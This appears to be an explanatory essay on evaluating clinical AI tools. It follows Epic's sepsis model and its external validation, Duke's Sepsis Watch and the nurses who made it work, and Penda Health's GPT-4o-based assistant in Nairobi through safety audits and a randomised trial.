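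Take 1,000 patients, 7 per cent of whom have sepsis. A model catches 80 per cent of the septic patients and raises a false alarm for 20 per cent of the others. It flags 56 of the 70 septic patients and 186 of the other 930. Staff have to check 242 patients to find 56, or 4.3 for each true case, which is a PPV of 23 per cent. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of patients with sepsis, then

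patients checked per true case = 1 + (f/s) × (1 − π)/π.

The hospital could raise the threshold, so that the model catches 60 per cent of septic patients and falsely flags 10 per cent of the others. Or another hospital, where only 2 per cent of patients have sepsis, could install the same model.

| Patients with sepsis | Threshold | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Checked per true case |
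|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | Lower | 56 | 186 | 14 | 4.3 |
| 7% | Higher | 42 | 93 | 28 | 3.2 |
| 2% | Lower | 16 | 196 | 4 | 13.3 |
| 2% | Higher | 12 | 98 | 8 | 9.2 |

All four rows could describe the same model with the same AUC, so a vendor who quotes only the AUC tells the hospital almost nothing about its nurses' workload.

The table also counts each patient once, but real models rescore patients continually. A patient scored every 15 minutes for three days gets 288 scores, any of which can trigger an alert.

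### What Epic's model had learned to predict

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. It was a penalised logistic regression, essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Epic disclosed the kinds of facts it used, including vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and existing illnesses. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. But the model was proprietary, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before independent researchers had evaluated it properly.

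A weighted sum is about as easy to understand as a learned component can be. The problem was the outcome Epic had fitted the weights to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic defined sepsis by billing codes. Hospital staff assign these codes to charge for treatment, so a code shows that somebody recognised the illness. The codes are a poor guide to when the illness began, and they leave out patients whose sepsis nobody noticed, although clinicians wanted warnings about patients they had not yet recognised.

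The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which made this worse because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. University of Michigan researchers later examined the model's scores for 77,000 adults in their own hospital. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model appeared accurate when the evaluation included scores it produced after patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis, when an alert came too late to be of much use.

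### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) drew public attention to these problems. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. The definition of sepsis combined federal surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes, which counted only if the patient's record also showed signs of inflammation and organ failure. By that definition, patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 per cent.

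The AUC was 0.63, far below Epic's figures. At an alert threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 per cent of the total. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 septic cases, so its sensitivity was 33 per cent. The PPV was 12 per cent, so staff would have had to check about eight patients to find each true case.

Without the system's help, doctors had also treated most of the sepsis patients it caught. Only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 patients it flagged.

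Epic replied that the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration, without the tuning a hospital must do before deploying the model. It said that a threshold of 6 suited a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and that doctors and ward nurses would want a higher one. It also said that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients, and that customers had "complete transparency" into the model.

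Epic was right that the threshold should depend on who receives the alert. But the model already missed two thirds of the septic patients, and raising the threshold would have made it miss more. Changing the threshold also doesn't change the model's AUC of 0.63. If hospitals had to tune the model for it to work, that tuning was an assumption of use, but many hospitals install such tools without testing them locally.

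Karandeep Singh, the Michigan study's senior author, said that Epic and the study defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients. He did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Both AUCs could therefore be correct. Epic may well have verified its model against its own specification, which defined sepsis in terms of billing.

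A hospital could not have predicted its own result from Epic's figures, because results varied widely between hospitals. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, report that outside tests of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

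### A second version, with local tuning

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also changed the outcome the model predicts to sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires signs of both infection and organ dysfunction.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own patients. The researchers set the threshold for each health system so that the model would catch 60 per cent of septic patients.

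| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV, counting each stay once | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Septic stays excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

These AUCs roughly match the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests. The new version beat the old one on every measure at every site. It still performed reasonably well, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

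The thresholds show why each hospital still has to test the model itself. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60 per cent of its septic patients. Epic also advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who became septic in that hour without one. At Michigan they made up 30 per cent of septic stays (last row of the table), so the model caught 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, or about 42 per cent of all septic stays. A hospital that draws blood sooner could use the model's scores for more of its septic patients.

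The definition of sepsis also affects the result. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. Under Sepsis-3, 5,832 of these involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.89. Under a definition based on SEP-1, the treatment standard the federal Medicare agency uses to judge hospitals, 2,366 did and the AUC was 0.94. Under a third definition, which the government uses for surveillance, the AUC was 0.85. The same model could therefore pass or fail a contract that required "an AUC of 0.90 for sepsis", depending on which definition was used.

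Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version without local tuning at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area, and scored it in two ways. When they counted each hospital stay once, the AUC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for each true one. When they checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. The usual method, counting each stay once, makes the system look better than it is because it uses the hours just before onset for septic patients and the whole stay for everyone else. The newer method's results depend on the time window chosen, and the study is a preprint, but the method comes closer to measuring what a nurse experiences.

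Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour mute would greatly reduce the number of alerts. In the Tufts data, however, the same mute lowered the AUC to 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance. Tuttle and colleagues suggest that an early false alert mutes a later one that would have mattered. A hospital therefore has to test muting along with the model.

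### Agreeing on sepsis at Duke

Duke had already failed with one alert system. Its pop-up fired more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 per cent of the notifications. In October 2015 a group of clinicians proposed trying again. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes how Duke's innovation institute developed the new system with the clinicians.

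The clinicians thought most failures happened after staff had recognised sepsis. SEP-1 requires dozens of steps within six hours, and staff often started treatment but missed later steps. Between March and August 2018, only 51 per cent of patients who became septic in Duke's emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. The team therefore designed most of Sepsis Watch to track treatment and a smaller part to predict sepsis.

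Because Medicare would judge the hospital by SEP-1, the team adopted a similar definition of sepsis. A patient needed at least two signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and a sign of organ failure. Clinicians from several specialties set the time windows and cut-offs. The team started in the emergency department because 68 per cent of cases arose within 24 hours of arrival there.

The model, a neural network, estimates every hour whether a patient will meet this definition within the next four hours. The team chose the alert threshold based on how many alerts one nurse could handle, and agreed on a maximum of four an hour. Clinical leaders cared most about PPV, the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, and accepted a model they could not interpret in return for better performance. At the chosen threshold, the PPV was one in five. The system listed about 21 patients on an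 average day, 14 who already met the definition and 7 at high risk, so the average load was well below four alerts an hour.

The alerts went to rapid response nurses, who look after deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. A nurse watched the list on a tablet and phoned the emergency physician about every patient on it who was septic or at high risk. The physician made the diagnosis, and the nurse could not start treatment alone. This is the wide-net arrangement that Epic described in its reply to Michigan, but Duke decided who would review the alerts before it set the threshold.

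Duke also used a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, modelled on a drug label, to write down how it assumed the system would be used. The sheet warned against using the system in intensive care without further evaluation, and told clinicians to stop using the model if its performance deteriorated or staff raised concerns.

### Three silent months

Sepsis Watch ran in shadow mode for three months before its launch on 5 November 2018. During this time the team tested the whole system, from data feed to tablet, and corrected differences in how the live data were formatted. They also left out one component of the model because it would have taken extra engineering work and made little difference to performance.

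Ward staff could not see the system's output during the trial, but a few clinical leaders could. They were told to contact the treating team if they noticed a patient who needed immediate help, which was the right decision even if it slightly disturbed the test. They also reviewed 50 high-risk cases after a delay of 72 hours. That sample is small, so if 10 of the 50 had sepsis, the true PPV could plausibly be between 11 and 33 per cent. Reviewing all high-risk patients for three months, at seven a day, would give about 630 cases, enough to estimate a PPV of 20 per cent to within about 3 percentage points.

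Shadow mode usually comes between tests on old records and live use. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that this stage exposes a model to the local mix of patients, equipment and working habits, which old training data may not capture. The guide also advises developers to compare results across groups of patients and to try difficult inputs before moving on. *AI as an intervention* recommends measuring an early outcome closely related to the one that matters, since a trial in shadow mode cannot change what happens to patients.

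Testing a sepsis alert silently has another advantage. Most definitions of sepsis require an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. A live alert may prompt a doctor to place that order, and the patient may then count as septic partly because of the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results for Epic's second version, which was already live. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for care.

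Hospitals have not settled on a standard way to run such a trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers used different terms, reported their trials differently and had no formal guidance. A hospital could call its test a silent trial whether it stopped after a month in which the data feed worked or continued until it had counted several hundred septic patients. Some hospitals do make the trial part of a formal approval. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, the shadow-mode results went into the safety case that British health-service standards require.

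### What the nurses added

When Sepsis Watch went live at Duke, rapid response nurses began phoning emergency physicians about patients the nurses had not examined. The two groups had rarely dealt with each other before. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the effects for two years. In *Repairing Innovation*, they describe how the system disrupted working relationships, which people had to repair before it could function as intended.

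Most of this repair work fell to the nurses. Some doctors reacted to their calls with indifference or suspicion and asked why the system had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," the nurse Dina Sarro says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Nurses began to read the patient's full record before they phoned, so they could present a clinical case and answer questions. The design team had not asked them to do this. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, the nurses also drew on their knowledge of colleagues' schedules and took care over how they spoke to physicians.

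The clinical leaders had given up interpretability because treatment for sepsis is much the same whatever its cause. Sendak and colleagues later concluded that a model's output need not be explainable, but clinical decisions still require reasons, and finding them takes a lot of work. By leaving interpretability out of the specification, the leaders had moved that work from the software to the nurses without anyone noticing.

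The team responded to what it learned. Nurses had been phoning a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass on messages about unfinished treatment. After the launch, the team had them call the patient's own nurse instead. A second version of the app, in January 2019, allowed longer comments and showed which treatments doctors had ordered as well as which were complete.

### Whether patients did better

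None of this shows that Sepsis Watch saved lives. The implementation study reports that the system was available 99.34 per cent of the time and that nurses used it throughout the six-month pilot, but the study includes no patient outcomes. Duke registered a trial to compare treatment and deaths before and after launch. The team had considered randomising patients, but feared that nurses trained on the system would change how they treated the comparison group too.

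Some later accounts overlook this gap. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits Sepsis Watch with improving care and mentions that 62 per cent of patients received antibiotics within three hours, but Sendak and colleagues give that figure as the hospital's performance before the launch.

The closest evidence on outcomes comes from a different deep-learning model, COMPOSER. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) compares care and deaths at two emergency departments before and after they introduced it. Compliance with the treatment protocol rose by 5.0 percentage points, and deaths among septic patients fell by 1.9 points. The researchers wrote that they knew of no earlier evidence of this kind for a deep-learning sepsis model, so they evidently knew of none from Duke.

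Before-and-after studies are also weak evidence here because care may have improved in other ways at the same time. Alerts may also lead doctors to test more patients and so find more mild cases, which would lower the death rate among "septic" patients even if nobody's treatment improved.

### Did building it together make the difference?

Sepsis Watch, which Duke built with clinicians, had an AUC of 0.94 on later emergency visits at Duke, compared with 0.63 at Michigan for Epic's first model, which Epic built alone. But the two tests differed in almost everything else, so we can't conclude that Sepsis Watch did better because clinicians helped build it.

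| | Epic's first version at Michigan | Sepsis Watch at Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults admitted to hospital | Adults in the emergency department |
| Source of training data | Other health systems | The same hospital |
| Definition of sepsis | Different in training and testing | The same in both |
| Type of model | Logistic regression | Neural network |
| Evaluators | Independent researchers | The developers |
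| Response to alerts | Not part of the test | Trained nurses and phone calls |

The choice of patients alone can make a large difference in AUC. In Boston, Epic's second version predicted sepsis within eight hours with an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. Duke licensed its model to a company in July 2019, which is another reason to want independent tests.

The PPVs, 12 per cent at Michigan and 20 per cent at Duke, are also hard to compare, because PPV depends on how common sepsis is among the patients being monitored. By Duke's definition, 6.5 per cent of adults who came to its emergency department had sepsis, compared with more than 20 per cent of those it admitted. If Epic's first model had the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as at Michigan, its PPV would be about 12 per cent among all the adults who came to Duke's emergency department and 33 per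 cent among those admitted.

Like Epic's model, Sepsis Watch used antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs, because they improved its performance. Its definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered a blood culture. Part of its success in testing may therefore come from picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

Epic's later model is also hard to reconcile with the simple explanation. Epic changed its definition of sepsis and the type of model, and results improved at all four sites in the 2026 study, although Epic had not built the model jointly with each hospital. Local tuning may have helped, but the untuned version at Tufts had an AUC of 0.86, within the range of the tuned versions. Choosing an outcome that clinicians cared about may have mattered more than building the model together, though Epic changed the first version only after clinicians criticised it.

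Duke is an unusual example of joint building because the developer and deployer belonged to the same health system, shared leaders and had no contract to negotiate. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees, and the team also needed weekly calls with Epic for six months to connect its software to the patient records. A hospital that spent 8,000 hours adapting Epic's model and training nurses to respond to it might have done just as well, but nobody has made the comparison.

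To compare the two models fairly, a hospital could first run both on the same patients without showing staff the alerts. It would set each threshold to produce the same number of alerts per day and count the septic patients each model identified before doctors acted. Independent clinicians would decide who had sepsis without seeing the scores. But the benefit of joint building may lie mainly in the nurses' work, which this test would not measure. To separate the effect of the model from that of the nurses' work, researchers would have to randomise hospitals among four arrangements: the bought or the jointly built model, each with either ordinary pop-ups or Duke's system of nurses and phone calls.

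A later trial of a clinical assistant in Nairobi showed that randomised trials of clinical AI are feasible, but a trial of a sepsis alert would have to be large. At Duke, 8.9 per cent of patients who became septic in the emergency department died in hospital. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of two percentage points in that death rate, a trial with two groups would need about 2,800 septic patients in each. Duke's emergency department would take two years to see that many, and randomising whole hospitals would require even more patients.

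## A clinical assistant in Nairobi, from first specification to randomised trial

Penda Health is a social enterprise that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. It rented a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and built an assistant called AI Consult around it, whereas Epic's customers bought a finished alert system and Duke trained its own model. AI Consult checks the notes a clinician types during a visit and points out possible mistakes.

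*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial report published in 2026 by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes how three organisations contributed to the tool. Easy Clinic, the Indian firm that supplies Penda's patient-record software, connected that software to the model. Penda and Easy Clinic together decided when the model would run and how its answers would appear on screen. OpenAI sold access to the model on its usual commercial terms and gave Penda computing credits and technical advice. It later funded and co-wrote the first study of the tool.

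Penda was therefore the deployer, but it also did most of the specification work that a developer would normally do. It could rewrite the model's instructions whenever a clinic reported a problem, but it could not inspect or alter the model. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult fell outside its scope.

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship and treats everything from infant fevers to high blood pressure. Penda had already tried software with hand-written rules. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year, helped by other work to improve quality at the same time. But the rules covered only some common conditions. A language model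 could comment on any visit, so nobody could write down the correct comment for every visit in advance.

### Version 1: advice on request

Penda launched the first version of the assistant in February 2024. Clinicians who wanted a second opinion clicked a button, chose a type of answer (such as a full review or a short summary) and received written feedback. Penda's technology team had tested the prompts on representative cases before the launch. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues report in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (2026) that very extensive instructions made the answers less flexible and less accurate, so the team could not cover every requirement by adding a sentence to the prompts.

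Penda's quality team then audited 100 randomly selected cases, scoring each answer from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge the last because the notes lacked enough detail. The team found no unsafe answers, and Penda felt confident enough to continue.

The audit found no harmful answers among the 99 it checked. By the 3/n rule, that excludes only rates of harmful answers above about 3 per cent. If the model had commented on every visit, a 3 per cent rate would have meant 30 harmful answers a day. The audit was a reasonable check for gross faults, but it could not show that harmful answers were rare.

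*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which trained physicians examined 1,469 of version 1's answers from July to September 2024. They judged 115 (7.8 per cent) potentially harmful and had major safety concerns about 37 (2.5 per cent). Penda's audit of 99 answers had found no harmful ones. Chance is a poor explanation for the difference, because at a rate of 7.8 per cent only about one in 3,000 random samples of that size would contain no harmful answers. But Penda's team may have kept its lowest score for answers that raised major concerns, and at a rate of 2.5 per cent, 8 per cent of samples would contain none. The physicians also looked only at full reviews, which clinicians chose in 15 per cent of their interactions with the tool and which are long enough to contain more mistakes.

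Some of the model's errors came from a lack of local knowledge. It expanded "FGC" in a clinician's notes as "female genital circumcision", when the clinician meant "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95 per cent as abnormal, although saturation is normally lower at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Penda relied on its clinicians to filter out bad advice, since they made every decision, but they did so only some of the time. In 67 of the 115 cases, the clinician appeared to have adopted the harmful advice wholly or partly, although follow-up found that no patient had come to harm. Clinicians changed nothing in 62 per cent of all the visits reviewed.

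Clinicians also often didn't consult the tool. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used version 1 in about 60 per cent of visits. Obong'o and colleagues analysed system logs and found that use rose from 4 per cent to 47 per cent between February and September 2024, so the 60 per cent figure may describe a later period or count visits differently. In interviews, clinicians said they used the tool mainly for unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar, but a clinician who has overlooked something usually has no reason to ask for help.

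### Version 2: red, yellow and green

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that ran in the background of every visit. It returned green if it found no concern, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a safety-critical one. Clinicians could ignore a yellow alert, which appeared as a bell. They had to acknowledge a red one before continuing, but could still leave their plan unchanged.

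Penda's quality team began by writing product specifications and acceptance criteria, then revised the design repeatedly as people used it. The first design showed only red alerts, so clinicians never learned of moderate problems. It also showed nothing when the notes were fine, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. Penda added the yellow bell for moderate problems and a green tick for notes that were fine.

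Penda's staff adjusted AI Consult's alert thresholds by rewriting definitions or changing examples in its prompt, because it had no numeric threshold like the one a hospital can change in a sepsis model. The prompt contained the patient's notes, background on Penda's clinics and a summary of clinical guidelines. It then defined each category to be checked, such as diagnosis or treatment, and gave examples of notes that deserved red, yellow or green. The model returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

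They wanted missing vital signs to trigger a red alert, because clinicians need these measurements to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. They put examples of missing vital signs in the prompt. But incomplete patient histories triggered too many red alerts. These alerts were not unreasonable, but to satisfy them all, Penda's clinicians would have had to change drastically how they recorded histories, so Penda chose a more lenient threshold. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take. OpenAI could not have found that fault by testing the model alone.

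Korom and colleagues say that the examples let Penda define precisely which gaps should trigger a red alert. This is true of gaps like those in the examples. For other cases, the model generalises from the examples, and nobody can tell from the prompt how it will do so. Doctors can discuss such examples more easily than a neural network's weights, and Agweyu and colleagues published the trial's full prompt. But Penda could only find out how many alerts a new example would produce by testing it on real notes.

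### When to interrupt

Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the treatment to the patient and found it awkward to take that back. Penda therefore ran the check instead when the clinician finished typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, and clicked elsewhere.

The new trigger caused its own fault. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, the software treated the click acknowledging the alert as a sign that the notes were finished, and sent them to the model. The model could then return another red alert about what the clinician had not yet written, and acknowledging that one could restart the cycle. Engineers found this loop in testing and stopped counting acknowledgements as triggers.

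Testing before launch did not reveal that response times would rise sharply when many clinicians used the tool at once. When Penda's staff watched clinicians at work in every clinic, they saw that advice was arriving too late to be useful. The engineers rewrote the code, and the average response time fell below three seconds. An eval that scored only the content of the answers would have missed the delay.

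Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had collected the medicines. No trigger could help with that, so Penda coached them to type during the visit.

### The "left in red" rate

Penda measured the share of visits "left in red" to find out whether clinicians acted on serious alerts. A visit counted if the model's last response in at least one category was red. When a clinician corrected a plan after an alert, the software checked it again, and the colour would usually change to yellow or green.

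Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic and ran it in shadow mode for the others, so it could calculate the rate for both groups. At first, both groups left 35 to 40 per cent of visits in red, which showed that the alerts were having little effect. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally sound and concluded that clinicians were often not seeing or not heeding them.

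From March 2025, Penda's managers and selected colleagues coached clinicians on the tool. Each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent for clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40 per cent for those without it. The share of visits in which the first response was red also fell, from 45 to 35 per cent, so clinicians may have learned to avoid some mistakes before any alert appeared.

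They may also have learned to write notes that the model would rate well, since it assessed both the original problem and the correction. Korom and colleagues checked the colours against independent physicians' ratings of the same visits. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error.

| Category | Left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
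| Tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colours were informative about history, diagnosis and treatment, but not about tests. Even a green tick gave limited reassurance, since the physicians found errors in a third of the treatment plans marked green.

Running the model silently also carried a risk, because clinicians in the comparison group could not see its alerts. One patient in that group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after a visit in which the model had produced several red alerts. Korom and colleagues concluded that the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. At Duke, a few clinical leaders had watched the silent output for such cases. An infant in the group with the tool also died, in the early weeks when red alerts did not reliably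 appear on screen.

### Fewer errors in the notes

The first study covered 15 clinics and 106 clinicians from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although the totals for their two groups add up to 39,579. OpenAI recruited 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the notes from 5,666 randomly selected visits. The physicians did not know that the study was about a tool or which clinicians had it.

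In the main period, from March onwards, visits with the tool had 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors (7 to 18) in relative terms. The study's other figures imply that about 29 per cent of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35 per cent of visits without it. About 49 per cent of visits with the tool had a treatment error, compared with about 57 per cent without it. The tool therefore prevented a treatment error in roughly one visit in 14, but the physicians still found one in about half of the visits with the tool.

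In February the reduction in treatment errors was only 4 per cent, and Korom and colleagues credit coaching for the later improvement. But Penda was also fixing the prompts and slow responses that month, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of better software. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap.

Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained a treatment error. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.22, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With errors in about half of the visits, this means they agreed roughly 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The disagreement makes the absolute error rates hard to trust, but it need not favour either group, because the physicians did not know which group each visit came from.

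A more important limitation is that the raters saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, with a median of 600 characters against 490 for those without it. Errors in taking the patient's history, which depend heavily on what the clinician writes down, fell the most, by 32 per cent. If two clinicians each asked how long a child had been coughing, but only the one with the tool recorded the answer, the ratings would favour the tool even though the care was the same.

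Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the notes, and by its ratings the reduction in treatment errors was 22 per cent rather than 13. They acknowledge that the effect may have been larger because a language model had also assessed the notes during the visit.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, but about 60 per cent did not respond. Among those who did, 3.8 per cent in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

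### A trial with patients' health as the main measure

The first study's main results were process measures, which record whether clinicians do what good practice requires, such as making a suitable diagnosis or prescribing the right medicine. The main measure in the *Nature Medicine* trial was an outcome measure, which records what happens to the patient. PATH, the non-profit organisation that sponsored the trial, describes the aim on its web page *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* as reducing the number of patients who return with unresolved problems or need emergency care.

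Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 of them to work with the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They randomised officers instead of patients because an officer who had learned from the tool would also apply that learning to patients seen without it. Research assistants who did not know the assignments phoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which reported events were treatment failures. These included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or a death.

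Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) in the control group. The crude odds of failure were about 8 per cent higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were 23 per cent lower (odds ratio 0.77, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two figures can point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the group with the tool, while Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088. Invented figures for two clinics show how this can happen.

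| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth in each clinic, but the overall failure rate looks worse because clinicians with the tool see a larger share of their patients at the clinic where failure is common. The trial's statistical model lets the underlying failure rate differ by clinic and by officer, so the reversal suggests that officers with the tool saw more patients at clinics where treatment failed more often anyway, or that a few of these officers had unusually many failures.

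The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it does not establish a benefit. Its confidence interval extends from a 45 per cent reduction in the odds to an 8 per cent increase, and the trial recorded fewer than 200 failures in all. Agweyu and colleagues also report estimates that favour the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their method produces some of this agreement by pulling each clinic's estimate towards the average. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, without mentioning that the group with the tool had more failures.

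The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 per cent. That was ambitious for a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13 per cent. If treatment failures also fell by 13 per cent, a trial would need about 128,000 patients to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, assuming the original trial's allowance for similarities among one officer's patients. NPR quotes Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, as putting the figure at about 139,000. At the trial's rate of enrolment, recruiting either number would take about three years.

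No serious adverse event appeared to result from the tool. By the 3/n rule, this excludes only rates above about one in 1,600 patients, and only if reviewers would have recognised every such case. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

### What the red alerts advised

The six physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the model's outputs that had triggered red alerts. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. The last two groups make up 4.2 per cent of the outputs. At that rate, Penda would have almost 6,000 such outputs a year if 35 per cent of its 400,000 annual visits produced one red alert each.

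Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. They had judged most of the advice sound, so the officers' usual mistake was probably failing to follow good advice completely. This fits OpenAI's claim that model performance is no longer the limiting factor, though a better model could still reduce the number of poor alerts, which was 42 in 1,000.

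The figure of 4.2 per cent is not directly comparable with the 3 per cent that the early audit seemed to rule out. Penda's team audited version 1, using a random sample of cases in which clinicians had asked for advice. The trial's physicians examined only red alerts from version 2, and their categories included advice that was inappropriate but not dangerous. Their sample included no green ticks, so it cannot show how often the model approved a dangerous plan.

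The underlying model may have changed as well. OpenAI says the first study used GPT-4o from August 2024. Agweyu and colleagues name a release from May 2025, although their trial began in April. Either the model changed during the trial or one of these dates is wrong. Penda designed AI Consult to make switching models easy, but a new model may respond differently to the same prompt examples, so Penda would need to recheck the thresholds after every switch.

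### Who paid for, rated and wrote the studies

| | First study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Raters | 108 physicians selected by OpenAI | 6 Kenyan family physicians |
| Authors | 10 from Penda, 7 from OpenAI, 1 from Nairobi County | 15, of whom 3 from Penda and none from OpenAI |
| Main measure | Errors in the notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |

OpenAI had an obvious interest in the first study's result and took part in the analysis. Agweyu and colleagues state that neither OpenAI nor the Gates Foundation helped design or analyse the trial. But two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda, and Mateen, PATH's chief AI officer, told NPR that he is working to bring the tool to health systems around the world.

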